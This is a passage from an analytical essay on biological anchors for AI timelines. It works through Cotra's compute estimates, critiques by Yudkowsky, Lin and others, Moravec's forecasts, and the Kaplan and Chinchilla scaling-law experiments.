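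Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All such beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so its evolution on Earth can't show whether this was easy or hard. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This strongly supports the theory that intelligence evolves easily, which implies far more observers. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example, where intelligence might arise on only one living planet in 10^1000, the assumption favours the easy theory by a factor of 10^1000.

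No ordinary evidence could outweigh a factor like that, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observations. Under the same assumption, anyone who thought there was even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist would have to be certain that they do.

People who reject the Self-Indication Assumption can still use the history of life to judge how hard intelligence is to evolve. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved memory, complex learning and tool use separately from humans. Our own existence didn't guarantee that other intelligent animals would evolve, so evolving a fairly intelligent animal from one with a simple nervous system is probably not extraordinarily hard. But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and evolving neurons could have been the lucky step. None of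 these animals reached human-level intelligence, either.

The timing of evolution is also evidence of how many very unlikely steps it took to produce intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, some of which would usually take much longer than an hour. In the rare attempts that succeed, each hard lock takes about the same share of the hour, and a similar share is left over. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce humans and had perhaps another billion left, which suggests a handful of very unlikely steps, and certainly not hundreds. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did.

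This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

Ahuja and Schmidt report an attempt by Ege Erdil to quantify this. Erdil started from a model of Hanson's in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10^20, and concluded that the evolution anchor should rise by no more than six orders of magnitude. The increase is much smaller than 10^20 because running evolution for longer raises the chance of success more than repeating it does. When success is unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. With six steps, a run ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed, so a run about 2,000 times as long would make up for odds of one in 10^20. With three steps, it would have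 to be about five million times as long. Erdil also argued that no correction is needed if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, since the last hard step was probably much earlier.

### An estimate from sunlight

Erdil also estimated evolution's computation without counting animals. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, nearly all of it from the Sun, and Landauer's principle limits how many bits that energy could erase. After rough deductions for inefficiency and for energy that evolution never used, he arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

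Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human. They reasoned that a joule of energy in a person yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight, much of which never reaches a living thing. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP and a best guess of 9 × 10^37 using the brain's energy consumption, and 2 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^37 using the whole body's. Both best guesses are less than a thousandth of Cotra's 10^41.

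These numbers are hard to explain. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the higher upper bound. Either the figures include other large deductions that the text doesn't explain, or they contain an error. The energy budget also gives little reason to reject Cotra's figure. If nematodes computed as efficiently as human brains, all 10^21 of them would need about 200 gigawatts, less than one part in 500,000 of that budget.

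Ahuja and Schmidt worked on the project part-time for two months and published it as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. They warn that converting energy into FLOP this way might be fundamentally flawed, and their estimate still leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment. The estimate gives little reason to replace 10^41 with a lower number.

### The genome as a parameter count

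Natural selection acted on genomes, which contain far less information than the brains that grow from them. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so two bits of information. That comes to 750 megabytes, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. In her genome anchor, Cotra supposes that engineers could also search among short descriptions of large brains. She imagines a model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome, that still performs 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain.

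Cotra uses machine-learning experiments to estimate how many training examples a model of that size requires. She also needs the horizon length, the subjective time that must pass before one example gives useful feedback. A genome's success in evolution depended on whether its owner grew up and reproduced, so she sets the horizon between one and 32 years, with an average of about five.

10^16 FLOP per second × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP per example

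A single example therefore takes more computation than the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Her median for the whole training run is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, enough for roughly two billion examples, or two to three per parameter.

Alexander objects that genome size is a poor guide to intelligence. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and much of the human genome relates to organs such as the kidneys. Under Cotra's rule, the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, so if only a hundredth of the genome were relevant to the brain, the compute requirement would fall about fortyfold, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. He also points out that each genome has to grow into a brain before anyone can test it. Cotra's long horizon already covers years of running that brain, but not growing it.

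It is much less certain that anyone could design such a model. Ordinary networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and this one would perform millions. Researchers would need to discover how a genome specifies a brain, or invent something equally good, and the usual training methods might not work on the resulting model. Cotra was quite sceptical that they could do this soon. She found it more plausible that developers would train an ordinary large network mostly on short examples, and that the size of the genome would indicate how many long examples they needed to add.

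She tested the idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She assumed that a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain could learn new video games as well as a person, and that training it would take one hour-long example per parameter. That comes to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which she priced at a little over $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that could learn a complicated game in a few minutes, and she took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. The failures are stronger evidence against her second version, which needs only ordinary networks, than against a genome-like design, because nobody knew how to build one.

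## How the brain-based estimates borrow from machine learning

The genome anchor depends on machine-learning experiments, because nobody can tell from a genome's size how many training examples a model would need. Cotra used the same experiments for three more anchors, which assume an ordinary neural network about as large as the brain. These three differ only in how long each training example lasts.

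She needed the experiments because the brain's speed alone is not enough to estimate how much compute a training run needs. Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors* that there is no direct way to convert the compute used to run a model into the compute needed to train it. A model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second might need one year of training experience or a billion years. In 2020, the only training runs anyone had measured were those of artificial networks.

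### From the brain's speed to a training total

Cotra calculates the training total as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples. She estimated the constants K and α at 1,700 and 0.8, based on theory and existing training runs.

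A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in that time. In Epoch AI's example, a model runs at 1,000 times the brain's speed and reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. It uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does, so speeding up a training run doesn't change the total FLOP it uses.

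The calculation starts with the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. Cotra multiplied this by ten, a factor based on judgement, because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

To estimate the model's size from its speed, she used the usual machine-learning ratio of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time a network runs. She assumed a transformative model would run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. That range seems reasonable because synapses carry a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies a model with 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.

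She chose a ratio of about 30, a little above the middle, because developers would want fewer parameters to reduce the data they need. That gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. The ratio reflects current design practice, and developers can depart from it. Mixture-of-experts models such as GShard, for example, use only a small fraction of their parameters each time they run.

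The table works through the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra considered the most likely, using its middle horizon of 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed | 10^15 FLOP per second | Biology |
| Model's speed, ten times higher | 10^16 FLOP per subjective second | Judgement |
| Parameters, at 30 FLOP each per second | 3 × 10^14 | Machine-learning ratio and judgement |
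| Examples, 1,700 × P^0.8 | 6.5 × 10^14 | Rule fitted to machine-learning results |
| Length of each example | 32,000 subjective seconds | Judgement |
| Training total | 2 × 10^35 FLOP | Product of speed, examples and length |

Her published median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower. The same calculation gives about 20 times her short-horizon median and about twice her long-horizon median. She used probability distributions instead of single values, which may explain these differences.

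The total in the table is about 2 × 10^11 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. A factor of ten comes from the less efficient design. The rest comes from the model having 660 billion subjective years of experience, compared with 32 for the person. That difference is the product of a factor of about 650,000 from the number of examples and a factor of 32,000 from the length of each example.

The rule for training data clearly doesn't describe how people learn, since a person has roughly as many synapses as this model has parameters but learns from only a billion seconds of experience. Epoch AI suggests that the neural-network anchors don't really correspond to any biological process, and that it would be more accurate to ask how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the brain. On that description, the anchors take the model's size from the brain and the compute needed to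 train it from machine learning.

### How long an example lasts

A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so its horizon is around a second. A model that spent years of subjective time trying to prove a theorem or write a novel would have a horizon of years if an overseer graded only the finished work. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called their length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short horizons last up to 17 minutes, her medium ones up to about 12 days, and her long ones up to 32 years.

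She thought short horizons would be enough to automate more than 5% of the work people do, including customer service calls and routine help with research. Her argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would also have to learn unfamiliar jobs or fields of research about as quickly as a person does. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, needs far more experience than a person does, and decades of use hadn't dramatically reduced that need.

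Cotra therefore expected developers to use gradient descent to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar for animals, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes about a generation to find out which of two animals learns better, comparing two models might take as long.

That last step is doubtful, because engineers can give feedback much sooner than evolution did. Cotra herself lists several ways to do it. An overseer can reward sensible behavior immediately, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. A model may not need to be equally good at everything. OpenAI Five had a horizon of about two minutes, and Cotra puts a typical Dota 2 game at about 20 minutes, but it still beat people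 because its fast combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

Even a few long examples can dominate the average, though. If 1% of the examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average horizon is more than three and a half days. Cotra also tried giving a fixed share of the data to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next one up, and so on. The average horizon was 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%.

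There was little evidence to choose between these possibilities. For the game-learning model that Cotra also used to test the genome anchor, her rule for ordinary networks gave 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million. (Her printed calculation uses 10^11 parameters, but the answer fits the 3 × 10^9 she mentions just before it.) That cost could explain why nobody had succeeded, but so could the method being unable to work at all.

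### How far each input moves the total

The brain's speed affects the formula's total in two ways. If the brain is faster than expected, the model has to perform more FLOP per second, and it also has more parameters, so it needs more examples. A tenfold increase in the brain's speed therefore raises the total by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. The central range for the brain's speed in Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) covers four orders of magnitude, which becomes a range of 7.2 orders of magnitude in the total.

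The table below changes one input at a time. The range for the exponent α is only illustrative.

| Input | Range | Effect on the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second | 7.2 |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 0.1 to 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Exponent, with K fixed at 1,700 | 0.6 to 1 | 5.8 |
| Exponent, with K adjusted to fit a model of 10^11 parameters | 0.6 to 1 | 1.4 |
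| Horizon length | 1 to 10^9 seconds | 9 |

The exponent has two rows because its effect depends on whether K changes with it. If K stays at 1,700, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 also changes the prediction for existing networks. A network the size of GPT-3 would need about 180 times as many examples. It makes more sense to adjust K so that the prediction stays fixed at about that size, where there are measurements, and let the curves diverge from that point. The exponent then matters much less than the brain's speed or the horizon.

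Jacob Hilton made such a calculation in a comment on nostalgebraist's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a post about DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments. Those experiments suggested that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, an exponent of 1. Hilton calculated that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they would need ten times as much compute as Cotra's rule implied.

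This correction raises the estimate, which is odd because Chinchilla showed developers how to reach a given loss with less compute. Someone extrapolating loss would therefore lower their estimate. The neural-network anchors rise only because Cotra takes the number of parameters from the brain and then asks how much data a model of that size should have. But a developer could still train the same model on the old amount of data and get the same result, or train a smaller model on more data. The higher figure is right only if a model must be about as large as the brain and must also be trained on the amount of data that makes the best use of compute, and nothing known about brains supports the second condition.

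### The six anchors and their weights

These are the medians and weights in Cotra's own report.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Uses the rule for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | No |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | Yes |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Yes |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | Yes |
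| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | No |
| More than any anchor predicts | None | 10% | No |

Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, the reverse of Cotra's figures. It also has slightly different medians, including 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one.

Cotra treated the long horizon as a cautious default. She thought there was an 80% chance that the compute it implied, or less, would be enough, though she could see how someone might put the chance at a third. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because it seemed quite plausible that developers could shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, while shortening it by five or six seemed harder. But several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the compute used in training, which would favour the short horizon.

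The last row covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. When she converted the compute requirement into dates, she assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

David Roodman also reviewed Bio Anchors. In the discussion of *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, one commenter inferred that Roodman objects to giving probabilities to models that contradict one another, and found this odd. Forecasters often weigh incompatible hypotheses, and reasonably so. A bigger problem is that Cotra adjusted the lifetime figure but not the evolution figure. Another commenter described the evolution figure as a soft upper bound, which is different from a best guess.

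By Cotra's reckoning, the anchors also imply that the models of 2020 should have been substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what people saw. An inconsistency would be hard to show, because GPT-3 could do things a mouse can't, such as write an essay, but lacked abilities a mouse has, such as finding its way around a house.

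### Whether the evidence of 2020 was strong enough

Cotra had to extend the rule for training data to a transformative model about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. For most of her horizons, she also had to extend it to a kind of training that nobody had made work. In 2020 there were no strong demonstrations of models learning new skills that take a person more than a few minutes to learn. The formula assumes that a network needs the same number of examples whether each one lasts a second or a year. The long-horizon estimate is too high if a model learns more from long examples than from short ones, and too low if the feedback from a year of activity is too vague to learn much from.

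Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) raises a more basic doubt, that the networks of the time might not have become generally intelligent at any size. Part of her argument concerns feedforward networks, which pass information through a fixed series of layers and have no memory. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough feedforward network can represent almost any function. Lin argues that this isn't evidence that deep learning will lead to transformative AI, because training doesn't find every function that a network can represent. For example, a network that has learned to add short numbers may fail on longer ones.

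Cotra had guessed, by contrast, that a large enough model trained on longer and longer sums would eventually get sums of any length right. This was one of her reasons for thinking that short horizons might be enough. Lin's example doesn't refute Cotra's guess. Lin acknowledged that her argument about feedforward networks doesn't apply to other designs, and she hadn't shown that those designs couldn't become transformative.

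Lin's more general objection, which doesn't depend on arithmetic, is that the brain may have some "special sauce", a design outside the range of current algorithms that researchers don't know how to find. Replying to a comment on the review, she argued that the probability assigned to this may matter more than the rest of the calculation, as long as forecasters can choose any value they like. The commenter, who considered even 5% generous, had suggested that Lin put the probability at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%. Lin agreed with this description of the disagreement.

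Changing the last row of the table from 10% to 50% raises the median of the whole forecast by at least six orders of magnitude, from somewhere near the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP to 10^41 or more, which is past the evolution anchor. Better measurements of the brain's speed wouldn't help to choose between the two percentages.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective judges that Cotra's assumptions have mostly held up where her contemporaries challenged them. This favours a number closer to hers than to Lin's. But the support came from watching later, larger networks succeed, which nobody could have done in 2020, and it is evidence from machine learning rather than from brains.

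### What agreement between the methods would show

If an extrapolation of machine-learning performance gave a compute requirement close to Cotra's, the two estimates would be less independent than they might seem. Epoch AI calls her report the work most similar to its own *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which takes its compute requirement from a scaling law for text prediction. Cotra gave her six anchors 90% of the total weight, including 75 percentage points for anchors that use a rule of the same general kind. Those anchors also assume that relations measured on existing networks continue for many orders of magnitude. If they don't, both estimates could be wrong.

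Some errors would affect only one of the two methods. The Direct Approach doesn't use the brain's speed, and Bio Anchors doesn't require an estimate of the loss a transformative model would have. Chinchilla also moved the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. Agreement between them would therefore be evidence in their favor, but only weak evidence, because Bio Anchors covers such a wide range. Its medians run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so a trend-based estimate could fall almost anywhere between those values and still be close to one of the medians.

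Comparing model sizes would be more informative. Cotra's figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters is based mainly on the brain, and it doesn't depend on the horizon or on the rule for training data. If extrapolating performance alone gave a similar size for a transformative model, the agreement would be harder to explain away.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the rule for training data either, so agreement between one of them and a trend-based estimate would be less circular. But Cotra raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold partly because artificial networks need so much data. The two anchors' medians are also 13 orders of magnitude apart, so a trend-based estimate that matched one would contradict the other.

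## Whether biology can set a target or an upper bound

Most of the objections so far concern which biological quantity to use and how to adjust it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks forecasters should not use any of these quantities. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a fictional dialogue with Moravec in 1988, an anonymous person in 2006 who has added up evolution's computation, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. He wrote every speaker's lines, including some good objections to his own view.

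### Why Yudkowsky rejects the comparison

The compute needed to build AI depends on what people know about intelligence. Someone who understood intelligence perfectly might build it on a home computer from 1995, while someone who understood nothing might have to re-run evolution. To predict when AI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how fast computing power and knowledge are growing, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the growth in computing power is easy to plot. The brain is a single example of what evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike ours.

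Yudkowsky then compares computation with energy. Nobody would conclude from the brain's 20 watts that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because we know that neurons use energy to pump ions across membranes while chips use it to switch transistors. We know much less about how a brain, or the first transformative AI, turns computation into intelligence. Yudkowsky expects that if we knew more, comparing their computation would look as silly as comparing their wattage.

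This shows that measuring two things in the same unit isn't enough to make them comparable, but not that computation is as poor a guide as energy. In a reply that *Biological Anchors* quotes, Karnofsky says he would take an estimate based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power for computation, if it reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation is a better measure. That seems right, but the evidence that AI improves with computation comes from machine learning, and studying brains alone wouldn't have provided it.

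Yudkowsky is nevertheless confident that a machine could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, so the brain can perform only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something, and it compensates by doing many things at once. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parallel parts can't always imitate a long sequence. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as the theoretical minimum for its computation. One commenter objects that this minimum applies only to computation that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. Another replies that even a brain that used energy efficiently could waste computation. Even if Yudkowsky is right about what is possible in principle, the first engineers to succeed may need far more computation.

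### Moravec's forecasts

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec, whose retina-based estimate Carlsmith later discussed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs.

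Moravec instead expected progress to come from better hardware. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade", but machines did not equal humans in that time.

Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, put the brain at 10^13 operations per second. Yudkowsky writes that Moravec predicted supercomputers would reach this speed around 2010 and that strong AI would follow at once. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Commenters on Yudkowsky's dialogue dispute that Moravec made this prediction. In the passage they quote, he expects supercomputers costing $10 million to be fast enough before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to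 reach the same speed by 2030. Another passage puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028.

Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's speed. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000, because the brain is about that much larger, and got 10^14 instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the required hardware in the 2020s and described AI as improving at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In an exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether he meant the typical researcher's hardware. If so, Hanson pointed out, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

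Whatever date Moravec had in mind, a computer as fast as his estimate of the brain wasn't enough to produce a machine as capable as a person. Cotra would say that he counted the computation needed to run a mind but not to train it. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks Moravec could hardly have known. In 1988, few AI systems needed a long and expensive training phase. Programmers wrote a chess program, for example, and ran it. Cotra's estimate corrects Moravec's mistake, which later became obvious, but it may contain another that nobody can recognize yet.

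This is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the next error will be an overestimate. Moravec's number was too low for the methods that followed. Also, not every forecast of this kind has failed. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, and that period isn't over.

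Yudkowsky also finds it suspicious that Cotra's median date was about 30 years away. Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. *Biological Anchors* reports that Matthew Barnett checked this by fitting a trend to past forecasts. The trend gave a gap of more than 30 years when he included every forecast, and the median forecast was 25 years away when he dropped predictions later than 2100. These results roughly fit the joke, but they are little evidence about the compute requirement, because Cotra's date also depended on prices, budgets and algorithmic progress.

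### New methods and brute force

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that developers will find a method that needs less computation before they have enough for the more demanding one. He considers the anonymous person's figure for evolution, 10^43 operations, predictably too high because it measures the computation needed to design a mind without any knowledge of how to do it. He estimates that the discovery of gradient descent had already lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude from that figure. He expects further discoveries to bring it closer to the computation of a single brain, though he calls both the evolution and brain figures bad anchors.

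Cotra did assume that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that if progress were that smooth, engineers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. They couldn't have, because the methods of the time couldn't make effective use of the extra computation. For example, the winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a machine-learning contest, averaged the predictions of 107 models because making one model larger didn't help much.

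Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs helps explain the disagreement. He calculated that two decades of better software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with a fiftieth of the winner's computation. The computation needed therefore halved about every three and a half years, even slower than Cotra assumed. But he also found that the old program couldn't reach modern strength just by running on more hardware. Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for an old achievement at a steady rate, but a new achievement may first require a different method. Transformative AI would be a new achievement, so Cotra's steady rate is a less reliable guide to it than it seems.

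However, a new method would not necessarily need less computation than Cotra estimated. It might be the only one that works, and it might need more computation, as deep learning did compared with the programs Moravec knew. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks how Yudkowsky can know that Cotra's estimate is too high if biological estimates are uninformative. He concedes that there is "some justice to that", but says that the biological figures reveal very little and that he has other reasons for expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new method of the kind he had in mind has appeared as of 2026.

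### A bound is not a median

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with many of these criticisms. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error whose compute Cotra estimated. He expects them to start with narrow systems and gradually broaden them, improving the designs and adding data along the way. He values her calculation for showing when compute should stop being the obstacle.

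Cotra projects that by about 2060, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once, and that by 2100 they could match the computation done by all the animals that ever lived. Karnofsky would be surprised if they still couldn't build transformative AI with that much. This upper bound is soft, though, because he worries about designing suitable training, and trial and error might not be able to teach some tasks at all.

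Yudkowsky had already included this defence in the dialogue Karnofsky was replying to. He first objected that a brain-sized network provides an upper bound only if such a network would work. He guessed that the GPT design, with the training methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later models have gone well past that, so this doubt is now much weaker. He also objected to using the biological estimate as the median of a wide distribution.

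The objection to the median is strong, as an example with made-up probabilities shows. Suppose we are 90% sure that 10^34 FLOP would be enough and know that 10^24 would not. If we spread the 90% evenly over the ten orders of magnitude in between, the median is about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, about 25,000 times lower than the 10^34 bound. A different spread would give a different median, and knowing the bound doesn't help us choose the spread.

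Karnofsky's forecast is an example of a bound becoming a median. He says he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a 60% to 65% probability of arrival by then, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic. Cotra made a similar compromise. According to *Biological Anchors*, she saw the compute needed to train one brain-sized model as a useful upper bound, found other reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and settled on using it as a central estimate. This is reasonable if the possible overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel, but nothing in biology shows that they do.

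Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on the dialogue, says that for a biological figure to be a real upper bound, researchers would have to find something close to the best algorithm soon after they had the computation to run it. They would then match the brain by the time they had as much computation as it uses, or sooner if evolution's algorithm was a poor one. But she acknowledges that computers passed Moravec's estimate years ago and human-level AI didn't follow. Either his estimate was too low, or researchers can have enough computation for a long time without finding the algorithm.

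### Birds, leaves and brains

The dispute runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Existence proof.** The brain shows that a physical system can achieve human intelligence with the brain's amount of computation.
- **Prediction.** The first engineers to succeed will need about as much computation as the brain, or some known multiple of it.
- **Upper bound.** Engineers won't need more computation than evolution used, because they could repeat what evolution did.

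Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly on muscle power, but they didn't show when people would fly. According to Yudkowsky, people were still saying in 1901, two years before the first aeroplane flew, that it would take another 50 years.

Only some features of birds were a good guide to what an aeroplane would need. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that their complexity was a poor guide. Birds are intricate, efficient and hard to understand, but evolution tends to produce intricate designs even where a simple one would work. Aeroplanes don't need feathers or flapping wings, but like birds they need enough power for their weight.

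Physics explains why this feature carries over. The power per kilogram needed for level flight is gravitational acceleration times speed, divided by the ratio of lift to drag. At 12 metres per second and a ratio of ten, a bird or an aeroplane needs about 12 watts per kilogram. An engineer who knew this could measure a bird to estimate how good an engine had to be.

There is no equivalent formula for intelligence, so we can't conclude from the brain that computation is the right quantity to compare. A forecast based on the wrong quantity can be precise but worthless. *Biological Anchors* imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too, once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length about every 18 years. Using a figure for the Moon's size that is about a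 tenth of the real one, the scientist predicts spaceships in 2052. Computation is a much better choice than length, but we know that only from machine-learning results.

Evolution's total effort was a valid upper bound on the effort needed to invent flight, but it was far too high to be useful. Engineers succeeded after a few decades of experiments with gliders and engines. The bound is also more reliable for flight than for human intelligence, which may have taken a lot of luck to evolve. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved powered flight separately, so repeating evolution would probably produce it again.

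Solar power is a similar case. Leaves were evidence that a device could capture energy from sunlight, but a typical crop stores only about 1% of the sunlight that falls on it, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. A natural example therefore shows that at least its own level of performance is possible, and engineers may eventually do much better.

The leaf is a poor basis for predicting solar panels. Nothing about it suggests that engineers would need very pure silicon, and how the two compare depends on the date and on what we measure. Alexander notes that human solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago, and may be better a few decades from now. Panels already capture a larger share of sunlight, but a leaf is far easier to make because it grows by itself. Similarly, a single multiple of the brain's compute can't serve as an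 estimate for both running a model and training it.

Evolution's effort has also been a safe upper bound for solar panels, which engineers developed without repeating the history of plants. But panels can't repair themselves or grow from a seed. Nobody has yet built a machine from scratch that does everything a leaf does, so the bound is untested for a complete artificial leaf. Cotra's virtual worker might be more like the panel, since it only has to do the brain's work. If it also has to learn unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a person does, as her long-horizon estimate assumes, it has to copy more of what makes brains hard to produce.

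## What scaling experiments have measured

The evidence that AI improves with computation comes from scaling experiments, in which researchers train models that differ in size and amount of training text. The researchers record each model's loss and look for a formula that fits all the results.

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model:

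L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink slowly as models and datasets grow. If *a* is 0.35, using ten times as many parameters divides the second term by only about 2.2 and doesn't change the third.

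To find the five constants, a program starts from a guess, compares the formula's predictions with the recorded losses, and adjusts the constants to reduce the errors. The search can get stuck, so the program repeats it from many starting guesses and keeps the best result.

Each training token takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to run the network and four to work out how to adjust it, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more, and the formula for loss gives the split that minimizes it.

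### The experiments of 2020 and 2022

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models at OpenAI ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, over eight orders of magnitude. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

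"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) gave one formula for how loss falls with compute and another for how it falls with data. The formulas had no term for irreducible loss, and the paper acknowledged that they would eventually fail. Beyond roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The paper suggested that at this point models might have learned everything predictable in text. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute the same year. Later models used far more and kept improving, so the contradiction looks like a fault in the formulas rather than a limit on language models.

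Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One set of experiments used nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Kaplan's team had recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data, but Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was, and most of their models were very small.

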